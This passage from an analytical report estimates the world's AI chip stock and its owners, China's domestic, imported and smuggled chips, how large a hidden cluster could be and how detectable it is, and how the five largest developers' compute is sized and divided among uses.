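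If the share exceeded 100% of the supply, the sales count would have to be too high. A share well below 100% is harder to interpret, because the rest of the supply could have gone into chips that Epoch doesn't track or been idle capacity. The ceiling also applies less well to China, which manufactures some AI processors in its own factories.

Packaging data gave a more accurate estimate than data center counts for Amazon's Trainium2 chip. Epoch first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million, based largely on two big sites and a guess about their share of the total. Amazon then disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million. In February 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley had used packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, which implies another 275,000 chips from 2024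 and a total of about 1.4 million. The match is partly luck, since Morgan Stanley made its forecast when most of the year was still ahead.

### From chips to owners

The next step is to divide the chips among their buyers. Nvidia regularly tells investors that the largest cloud companies account for roughly half of its data center revenue, but it doesn't say how much each one buys, so Epoch AI relies on estimates from financial analysts and market researchers. For instance, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, equivalent to about 21% of its data center revenue.

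Epoch compares these shares with the companies' capital spending. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024, even though Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centers. Epoch therefore raised its 2025 estimate to about 13%, which is a sensible judgment but not a measurement.

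Five companies (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle) own around 60% of all Nvidia AI compute, and xAI owns at least 3%. Roughly a quarter belongs to owners that Epoch doesn't list individually, many of them "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is unusually easy to track because it has disclosed both its GPU count and its power capacity. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW of power capacity, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Epoch's method for estimating chips from a data center's power gives 1,454 watts for the same type of GPU, so the method works well at least for H100s.

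Epoch estimates that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) installed at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000. It then adds 79,000 GPUs that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed. But its total GPU count rises by only about 23,000, from 497,000 to 520,000, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The discrepancy is 56,000 GPUs. Most of these are probably Blackwells, so together they would equal over 100,000 H100e, which is more than the width of the interval.

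### Chips in China

Estimates for China are much less certain. Chinese companies get chips from official imports, domestic production and smuggling. They also rent chips abroad, which the counts below leave out.

| Source of the chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Official Nvidia sales since 2022 | 400,000 | Not given |
| Huawei, 2024 | 180,000 | 130,000–240,000 |
| Huawei, 2025 | 530,000 | 450,000–620,000 |
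| Cambricon, 2024–2025 | 35,000 | Not given |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips, 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1,600,000 |

The legal and domestic rows add up to about 1.15 million H100e. That agrees with an Epoch figure of 1.16 million for the end of 2025, which chipbriefing's *Weekly* quotes from a press report. Adding smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world's stock.

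China's official chip imports look much larger in units than in compute. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export controls, and it is far weaker than an H100. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which is about 1.5 million chips at $12,000 each. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts them as only about 220,000 H100 equivalents.

Official imports could also grow quickly. In January 2026, the United States began allowing exports of the much stronger H200 to China case by case. According to IFP, a US think tank, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than 2 million of them. An H200 counts as one H100e, so delivering all those orders would have more than doubled China's stock.

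Published figures for Huawei's 2025 production differ by a factor of about four. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascend chips, the investment firm Bernstein expected 700,000, and the US Commerce Department gave 200,000. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Huawei relied on imported memory and on processors made by TSMC until the United States tightened its export controls, so such a count would miss many of its chips.

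SemiAnalysis forecast only 15% more Huawei chips than Bernstein, but over 40% more computing power. Bernstein expected equal numbers of the older 910B and the newer 910C, while SemiAnalysis expected mostly 910Cs, which are more than twice as powerful. At Epoch's conversion rates, Bernstein's forecast comes to about 390,000 H100e and SemiAnalysis's to about 560,000.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* used 200,000 Huawei 910Bs for 2024, but Epoch now estimates about 400,000. Even the higher estimates are small by world standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes a "very aggressive" assumption of 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, and finds that they would still provide only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

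### Estimating smuggling

Epoch estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It starts by adding up the chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains, according to indictments and press investigations. By the end of 2025, these came to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch lowers that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the figure to account for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that authorities and journalists have detected about a quarter of the total. The result is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

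The detection rate is largely a guess, informed by how often tax evasion and corporate fraud come to light. The tally of cases is also fragile, because two of them make up almost 90% of it. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centers, and nobody has proved that the missing roughly 50,000 went to China.

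The other method starts with sellers in China. Epoch estimates how many vendors trade in smuggled chips and how many chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that don't pass through these vendors. A vendor might sell between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, so this method is even less precise. It gives about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch then averages random draws from the two models to get its combined estimate of 660,000. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two models' errors are largely unrelated. But both models depend on what the same few journalists and investigators notice, and some chips appear in both sets of evidence, so the combined interval is probably too narrow.

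Other published estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Part of its evidence was 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. CNAS (2025) inferred a stock of around 100,000 H100s from these listings, but called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate through 2025 and arrived at 452,000 H100e.

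Epoch AI's figure is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in compute but only 23% higher in number of chips. The rest of the gap exists because Epoch assumes the chips were newer. It thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, citing the Supermicro indictment and a *Financial Times* investigation that found the B200 widely available in China. The three estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work and Epoch adapted CNAS's model of the resale market.

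Smuggled chips don't add to the world total, because Nvidia already recorded their sale. They only move from one owner to another. Until April 30, 2026, Epoch's database of chip owners included them in the category "Other".

### Why a known owner may have no known location

Epoch's coverage of deployed AI compute rose from about 15% in November 2025 to 46% in December 2026. The later figure has a wide interval (30% to 79%) because both the compute at the listed sites and the world total are uncertain.

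About 3 million H100e were at known sites, based on the 15% figure and a world total of 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million to an owner, so at least 12.7 million had a known owner but no known location.

The two counts differ because they use different evidence. Nvidia's accounts and analysts' estimates can show roughly how much Oracle bought, but not where it put the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, and that about 250,000 were at Stargate Abilene by September. The other half were in data centers this evidence doesn't identify, or still on their way to one.

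Delivery times also matter a lot when the market is growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Nvidia often records a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, which then has to build and ship the server before a data center can install it. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about a fifth of all the chips ever sold were sold in the latest quarter. A three-month delay would leave about a fifth of the world's AI compute sold but not yet running.

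The list of data centers is also incomplete by design. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. So for most of 2026's chips, a missing location probably means that the site is small, old or unfinished, not that anyone is hiding it.

The two counts seem broadly compatible. The listed sites have 15.1 GW of IT power. If they have between 79,000 and 124,000 H100e per 100 MW, as New Carlisle and Abilene do, they hold 12 to 19 million H100e. Dividing by 46%, their estimated share of the world total, gives 26 to 41 million worldwide. Subtracting the fifth that may not be running yet from a sales total of about 43 million in early December gives around 34 million, which is within that range. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch calculated the 46% from its own sales data.

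In China, the gap is larger. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, or about 78,000 H100e. Adding the 53,000 at Wuhu gives 131,000, a small part of the 1.8 million that Chinese companies probably had at the end of 2025. For this reason, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

### How large a hidden cluster could be

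Koopmanschap and Barten use the count of chips by owner to estimate how much compute someone could have hidden in a single cluster. They subtract the 15.7 million traced chips from a total of 20.2 million, which leaves about 4.5 million. Chinese companies collectively own 1.12 million of these, and a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners holds 3.36 million. They expect further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for", which they take as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Their "chips" are almost certainly H100e, since the totals match Epoch's.

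The subtraction is sound, but the final step from 4.5 million to 1 million is a judgment. Part of that reduction is easy to defend. Tesla, for example, has disclosed 120,000 H100e, and many neoclouds advertise their chips to customers. But the 3.36 million probably also includes smuggled chips, which Epoch had not assigned to China in the data behind these figures. Those alone could amount to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e, and their holders have good reason not to disclose them.

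A bigger problem is that the bound excludes every chip with a known owner, even though those chips could be in a hidden cluster. Most of the traced chips had no known location. A large company could put several hundred thousand of its own chips in an undisclosed building without changing the count of owners, and so could a government that took over a company's chips. The bound therefore limits what an unknown buyer could have, but is much less informative about companies and states known to own chips.

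In another respect, the bound is too high, because it assumes that someone could gather all the untraced chips in one place. They are probably spread among dozens of neoclouds, universities and other companies, and smugglers often sell a few hundred at a time. A cluster of a million H100e would also need about 800 MW of IT power even with Nvidia's recent chips, which would make it about as large as Abilene and among the easiest sites in the world to find. The largest cluster that could stay hidden is probably much smaller than a million H100e, though hidden compute spread over many sites could add up to more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect techniques for training across distant sites to make the distinction between one cluster and many sites less important.

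Errors in the underlying data can be as large as the bound. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from "Other", which had inflated that category by around 1 million H100e. Chips from companies that Epoch doesn't track could add as many as 2 million more. The bound uses data for the end of 2025, and it grows with the market. If the same share of chips is untraced at the end of 2026, the bound will be more than 2 million H100e.

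Even at its original value, the bound allows for a hidden cluster as large as the largest any company is known to have. It would be evidence against a claim that some unknown group has ten times OpenAI's compute, but it can't show that nobody is secretly training an advanced model.

### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, which they equate with about 10,000 H100e, but might miss smaller ones.

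The 10 MW figure comes from a single data center classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below. But those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the test didn't cover sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The real limit could be anywhere in that range, and better images or software might lower it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure depends on one analysis and does not establish the smallest detectable size.

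Recognizing a data center in an image is also much easier than finding one in a whole country. Someone searching a million buildings with a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would have 1,000 false leads to check. Epoch has trouble finding sites under 100 MW, ten times Clymer's limit. An analyst could therefore probably detect a site between 10 and 100 MW if they had a reason to look at it, but could easily miss it without a tip.

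Detection has a physical limit because small data centers look like other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100e usually needs cooling equipment that would look out of place on an ordinary building of the same size. At around 1,000 H100e, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 there may be nothing distinctive on the outside.

Ten megawatts supports about 12,000 H100e with the chips at Abilene, but only about 2,700 with those at Huawei's site in Wuhu. A hidden cluster of Chinese chips would therefore need a larger and more visible building to provide the same compute. Newer chips will steadily increase the compute that 10 MW can support.

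That amount is enough to violate some proposed agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100e running at a third of its rated speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days and 10²⁵ in less than three weeks, but would need almost five years to reach 10²⁷. Satellites could therefore help enforce the highest limits but would be a weak safeguard for the lowest.

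Electricity records can narrow the search because data centers use a lot of power at a nearly constant rate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, though this is likely an undercount. Investigators could check a list that short one site at a time. The same source estimates 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, but millions of ordinary commercial customers use similar amounts of power at that size. Even among large users, some factories and cryptocurrency mines have the same steady demand. The United States alone has at least 137 such mines, so power records can identify sites to inspect but can't prove that they run AI. Getting the records also requires cooperation from utilities, which an outside analyst usually won't have.

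Whistleblowers can reveal what a building is for and who uses it, which images and power records cannot. They are most likely to exist at large sites, where many people build, supply and operate the facility. Smaller sites have fewer potential whistleblowers, so this source weakens at the same sizes as the others. It is still valuable because it can fail for different reasons. For example, a dozen employees may know the real purpose of a site that looks like a warehouse from above.

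Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even all these methods cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They give no probability for either claim, and they note that public information does not show how much better intelligence agencies could do by combining the same methods.

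## Working out how much compute each developer has and what it is used for

The accounts of Nvidia and its customers show roughly how many chips Microsoft, Oracle or Google owns, but not whose models run on them. A chip that Google owns may be used to train a Google DeepMind model, rank advertisements or run Anthropic's models for its customers. To estimate one developer's total compute, an analyst has to find out who uses the chips, and most of the evidence for that is financial.

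### Owner, operator and user

The owner, operator and user of a data center can be three different companies. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners run the data centers and provide the land and power, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public, shows this dependence. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while leases it had signed but not yet begun came to about $321.4 billion at the end of June (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). A search for chips and buildings in Anthropic's own name would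 therefore miss nearly all the compute it uses.

xAI used to be the exception. Epoch AI calls it the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. SpaceX has since bought it, so SpaceXAI now draws on a parent company's fleet, as Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs do.

The parent companies also rent chips to competitors. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Under the terms in SpaceX's S-1, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX's filing revealed part of Anthropic's compute five months before Anthropic's filing became public. Google, which rents chips to Anthropic, has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026. An analyst who assigned each parent's whole fleet to its own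 laboratory and then added the chips Anthropic rents would count many chips twice.

Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for the chips and books all the revenue from these sales, whereas before 2026 OpenAI didn't pay for the chips and booked only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so it includes these chips in its total for Anthropic but probably not in its total for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including these chips might raise OpenAI's total by around 25%. A good reason to leave them out when judging what a developer could build is that the developer may not be able to move them from customers to research.

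### OpenAI at the end of 2025

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its total compute over time. Its year-end figures are 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025, the last of which is an estimate.

To estimate the number of chips from power capacity, an analyst has to know the mix of chip types. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, because OpenAI mostly used Nvidia chips and rented them on contracts lasting several years. If Nvidia sold a million H100s needing 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s needing 1,000 watts each, the H100s would account for 60% of the power, so Epoch would count an extra 100 MW at OpenAI as 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s.

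The mix of chips matters a great deal for 2025, when Nvidia was replacing its Hopper chips with Blackwells. If all the chips were H100s, at about 1,450 watts per installed chip, 1.9 GW would support 1.3 million H100e. If they were all GB200s, it would support 2.3 million. OpenAI had both kinds, and Epoch's central estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Several uncertainties contribute to that interval. OpenAI rounded its power figures, and the 2025 one might also be slightly inaccurate. Chips enter service between half a quarter and two quarters after they appear in Nvidia's accounts, and a longer delay means that fewer of OpenAI's 2025 additions were Blackwells. There is also the 10% chance that the 1.9 GW includes cooling. Epoch considers that unlikely partly because it would leave OpenAI with just over a million H100e, which seems too few.

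OpenAI's spending provides a second estimate:

H100e in use = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are full-year totals, but the formula uses the spending rate on December 31. If spending grew smoothly, that rate had reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch's spending model gives 1.64 million H100e, which implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour at that spending rate.

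The two results are only 6% apart, which is good evidence for both because the methods need quite different assumptions. One depends on watts and Nvidia's product mix, the other on rental prices. But neither method is precise enough for us to expect agreement this close. The spending model's interval runs from 1.14 to 2.41 million, so the medians could easily have been 30% apart even if both models were sound.

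Nvidia's annual report provides a weaker check. In it, Nvidia says that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. This is almost certainly OpenAI, which uses those words to describe itself. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of all the compute Nvidia had sold by then, which is consistent with a meaningful amount of revenue, although Nvidia didn't define "meaningful".

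The methods agree less well for the end of 2024. The power model gives 384,000 H100e (276,000 to 485,000) and the spending model gives 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000). Rounding is a bigger problem for the smaller power figure, since an error of 50 MW is 8% of 0.6 GW but less than 3% of 1.9 GW. The spending model has a more serious weakness, because it depends on a guess about how fast spending was rising at the turn of the year. Smooth growth would put the annual rate at about $10 billion on December 31, 2024, 50% more than the total for the year. If most of the growth came later in 2025, the rate was lower, and a rate of about $7.7 billion would make the two estimates agree. Epoch reasonably prefers the power model, because OpenAI's power figures are for the dates in question and need no interpolation.

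### Anthropic, a harder case

Anthropic has published no comparable power figure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the S-1 names the kinds of chip the company uses, but not how much of each it uses or its total compute in gigawatts.

The best available estimate of Anthropic's compute comes from a memo OpenAI sent to its investors, which Kim reported on in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9 GW. OpenAI might have wanted the figure to be low because it was promoting its compute advantage over Anthropic. Epoch AI allows for this with a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

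Epoch then assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew about half of that power. Trainium2 provides about 754 H100e per megawatt, while Anthropic's Nvidia chips and Google TPUs provide about 977. The average is 865, and multiplying it by 1,377 MW (the middle of Epoch's range) gives 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. The Trainium2 share is a guess, but raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%.

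Anthropic's spending points to a much smaller fleet than its power capacity does. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, which is low for a company with about 75% of OpenAI's power capacity. Epoch suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, that its chips may be cheaper or less power-efficient, or that the two figures may use different accounting.

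Anthropic's filings now make it possible to test the first of these explanations. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, so they must have been about $4.4 billion in the 2025 period. If the leaked total of $6.8 billion is right, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That falls between the roughly $2.0 billion for the quarter before and $3.4 billion for the quarter after, both calculated from figures in press reports on the filing.

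So the leak looks accurate, assuming it covered the same costs as the line in the filing. A leaked revenue projection that Epoch AI cites was even closer, at $4.5 billion for 2025 against $4.59 billion in the filing. But that projection dates from December 2025, when most of the year's revenue was already known.

Late growth explains very little. According to the quarterly figures, Anthropic was spending around $11 billion a year at the end of 2025, still less than half of OpenAI's $24 billion. If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e at that rate of spending, it paid roughly $1.10 per H100e-hour, about a third less than OpenAI. It may have paid that little, since TPUs and Trainium chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, or the memo's figure may have been too high.

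Project Rainier, the set of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic, is evidence for the memo's figure and a low price. Epoch estimates that the main campus, at New Carlisle in Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e. A site in Mississippi with another 200,000 H100e was probably Anthropic's too. If Anthropic had paid OpenAI's price, its spending would have covered only about 750,000 H100e in total. That would leave 280,000 H100e, or 80,000 if the Mississippi site is counted, for all its Nvidia chips, TPUs and other Trainium chips, which seems too few for a company that rented large numbers of them. This evidence is imperfect because Epoch estimated the campus's size itself and used that estimate to choose the Trainium2 share in the main model.

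Amazon's disclosed total of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips supports the same conclusion. Together, these chips would draw about 1.2 GW. If they accounted for half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW, Anthropic was using 58% of them, which is believable for by far their largest outside customer.

### Why spending is becoming a worse guide

The spending method will probably be less accurate for 2026, because compute prices now vary more. Google's deal with SpaceX costs $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. That is roughly four times the rate Anthropic seems to have paid in 2025.

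Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. At $1.10 per H100e-hour, this would pay for over 4 million H100e. At $4.50, it would pay for only about a million, fewer than Epoch thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The average price Anthropic paid lies between the two. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explains that Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but ran short and bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. An outsider who doesn't know how much compute Anthropic bought at each price can't reliably convert its total spending into an amount of compute.

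Future commitments are even less useful as a measure of current compute, and the published totals differ widely. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) appeared on October 26, 2026. Three days later Tom's Hardware reported roughly $800 billion, and on November 2 Anthropic's amended filing gave about $895 billion. The $567 billion figure includes up to $150 billion of planned spending without a fixed commitment, which the $895 billion figure excludes. Only about $70 billion of the $895 billion is due within a year.

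Leaked accounts have similar problems of definition. Epoch AI rates each figure in its company database as "confident" or "likely", and warns that companies sometimes make false claims and may follow different accounting practices. Its spending data covers yearly expenses but not the upfront cost of building data centers, so a developer that builds its own site would appear to spend much less in the first year than its construction bill suggests.

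### The five largest developers

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers the five developers that Epoch believes had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. All are American, partly because Epoch knows the American industry better. The table gives the medians and 90% intervals from Epoch's models, in thousands of H100e.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Main source of uncertainty |
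|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 (276–485) | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | Meaning of the power figure; mix of chips |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | DeepMind's share of Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 (842–1,717) | Reliability of a rival's estimate |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124–480) | 996 (606–1,638) | The laboratory's share of Meta's fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 203 (171–237) | 635 (587–787) | When part of Colossus 2 started up |

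We can't tell from these estimates which developer had the most compute. OpenAI has the highest median for 2025, but its interval overlaps heavily with DeepMind's, and DeepMind's median is higher for 2024. The five developers' medians for 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100e. If a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were running worldwide, and the five had 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, the world total falls to about 12 million and their share rises to half.

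The SpaceXAI estimate is the most precise because nearly all the company's compute was at two well-documented sites. Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had 278,000. Epoch AI gives a one-third chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was also running, and adds about 61,000 H100e for smaller sites and rented chips. Epoch's announcement of September 9, 2026 gave an earlier version of the estimate, 615,000 H100e.

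Google's problem is one of definition as much as measurement. Epoch estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and that about 3.4 million were in operation. Google's chief financial officer has said that around half of its machine-learning compute serves the cloud business, though it isn't clear whether she meant half the power, the cost or the calculating capacity. The cloud half includes chips rented to outsiders such as Anthropic, but also chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

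0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46% of Google's operating fleet

The evidence for these shares is thin and partly contradictory. SemiAnalysis estimated that training and research at DeepMind took roughly 40% of Google's compute. If the cloud business took another 50%, an implausibly small 10% would remain for the Gemini app, AI answers in search, advertising and everything else Google does internally.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, also reports $16.8 billion of 2025 spending on "Alphabet-level activities", mostly shared AI research. This is close to the $19.2 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development, and Google pays less for its chips than OpenAI does, so DeepMind may well have had a million H100e for research alone. But the category also includes legal, personnel and philanthropic costs. Even with perfect accounts, the estimate would depend on whether DeepMind's work on advertising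 systems is counted as frontier AI.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which perhaps 1.7 million were operating, and it uses many of them to choose which posts and advertisements to show users. These recommendation models are large transformers, the same type of neural network that underlies chatbots. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but this included spending unrelated to AI. Analysts put the share for recommendations at 50% to 60% in mid-2025, before Meta began recruiting heavily for frontier AI. Epoch estimates the share for Meta Superintelligence Labs at 52%, with an interval from 33% to 81%, and says this estimate is rough.

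Meta had also begun to rent chips, and the filings of one supplier, CoreWeave, were more useful here than Meta's own statements. CoreWeave had signed a contract with Meta worth about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had revenue of about $2 billion. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 45% and 20% of it, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. Meta was therefore paying at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the contract's full rate, so most of the contracted capacity can't have been available at the end of 2025.

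By late 2026, all these figures were almost a year old and certainly too low. In testimony cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 compute bill at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 bill. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. The owner's total compute has become less informative for SpaceXAI too. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, but only about 1.1 million of that was left for its own lab after Anthropic's share.

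### What the compute is used for

A developer divides its compute among serving customers, running experiments and training the models it releases. Experiments include small trial runs, generating synthetic training data and training models it never releases. Public evidence on this split covers only a few companies and periods.

| Developer and period | What is known of the split |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Final training runs took 9.6% of spending on research compute |
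| OpenAI, 2025 | About half for research and training, half for serving users |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 44% for serving customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% for serving customers; at least 66% for training, research and internal use |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | Final training runs took 22.6% of spending on research compute |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | Final training runs took 12.3% of spending on research compute |

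The estimates for final training runs come from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Most of their models are public, so Denain and Wu could estimate the FLOP used to train each one and convert it into money:

Cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

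Utilization is a chip's actual speed as a fraction of its peak speed. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.2 million if each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, runs at 25% utilization and costs $2 an hour. Denain and Wu used a utilization range of 15% to 35% for the main phase of training and a price range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They matched each company's spending to models released one quarter later, because a developer pays for a model's research before releasing it.

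The percentages are quite uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%. The percentages also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments often leave chips idle, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

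Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. The finding that final runs account for a minority of research compute spending is much stronger, because it holds for three companies with budgets ranging from $141 million to about $5 billion.

For OpenAI in 2025, the even split may understate research's share of compute. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that leaked accounts show $10.6 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending went to Microsoft. If all of that paid for compute, it was 65% of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing, and any research run on other suppliers' chips would raise that share. Either more than half of the compute went to research, or the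 total was higher than reported, or OpenAI also paid Microsoft for something else.

Anthropic's figures are more trustworthy because they come from a regulatory filing, but the categories don't match the ones an outsider wants very well. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers accounted for at most $2.4 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, and free access to its model Claude for at most another $640 million. The rest, at least $5.9 billion, includes training, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude. When an Anthropic engineer asks Claude to write code, the cost counts as research and development, even though the engineer is running a finished model.

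Researchers' use of coding agents could become large. Epoch AI found that the value of this use at OpenAI had recently been doubling about every month. A rising research share in the accounts therefore doesn't necessarily mean bigger training runs. The accounting categories also don't separate capability research from safety research.

Evidence about sites, power and total spending can't fill these gaps, because the same chips can do all of this work. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and has software that distributes jobs among chips from four suppliers. Switching a thousand chips from serving customers to running an experiment doesn't show up in satellite images, and the cloud company may charge the same hourly rate for both uses.

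Even when a company builds a cluster for training, the cluster's size is only an upper limit on how many chips a training run uses. Meta said in 2024 that it would use a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 GPUs.

An outsider also can't work out the size of a run from annual shares of compute. Suppose that half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and that final runs again took a tenth of that research compute. Final runs would then account for 5% of the year's compute, which could mean 5% of the fleet for the whole year or 60% of it for a month. The developer's record of which jobs ran on which chips would distinguish the two, but an outsider could rely on it only if someone independent had audited it.

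## Estimating research staff and skill from public records

Analysts estimate how many researchers a developer has, and how skilled they are, from headcounts, professional profiles, author lists, citation databases and job advertisements. Each source covers a different group of people, and none exactly matches the people who improve the developer's best models, the group analysts want to measure.

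### Headcounts and professional profiles

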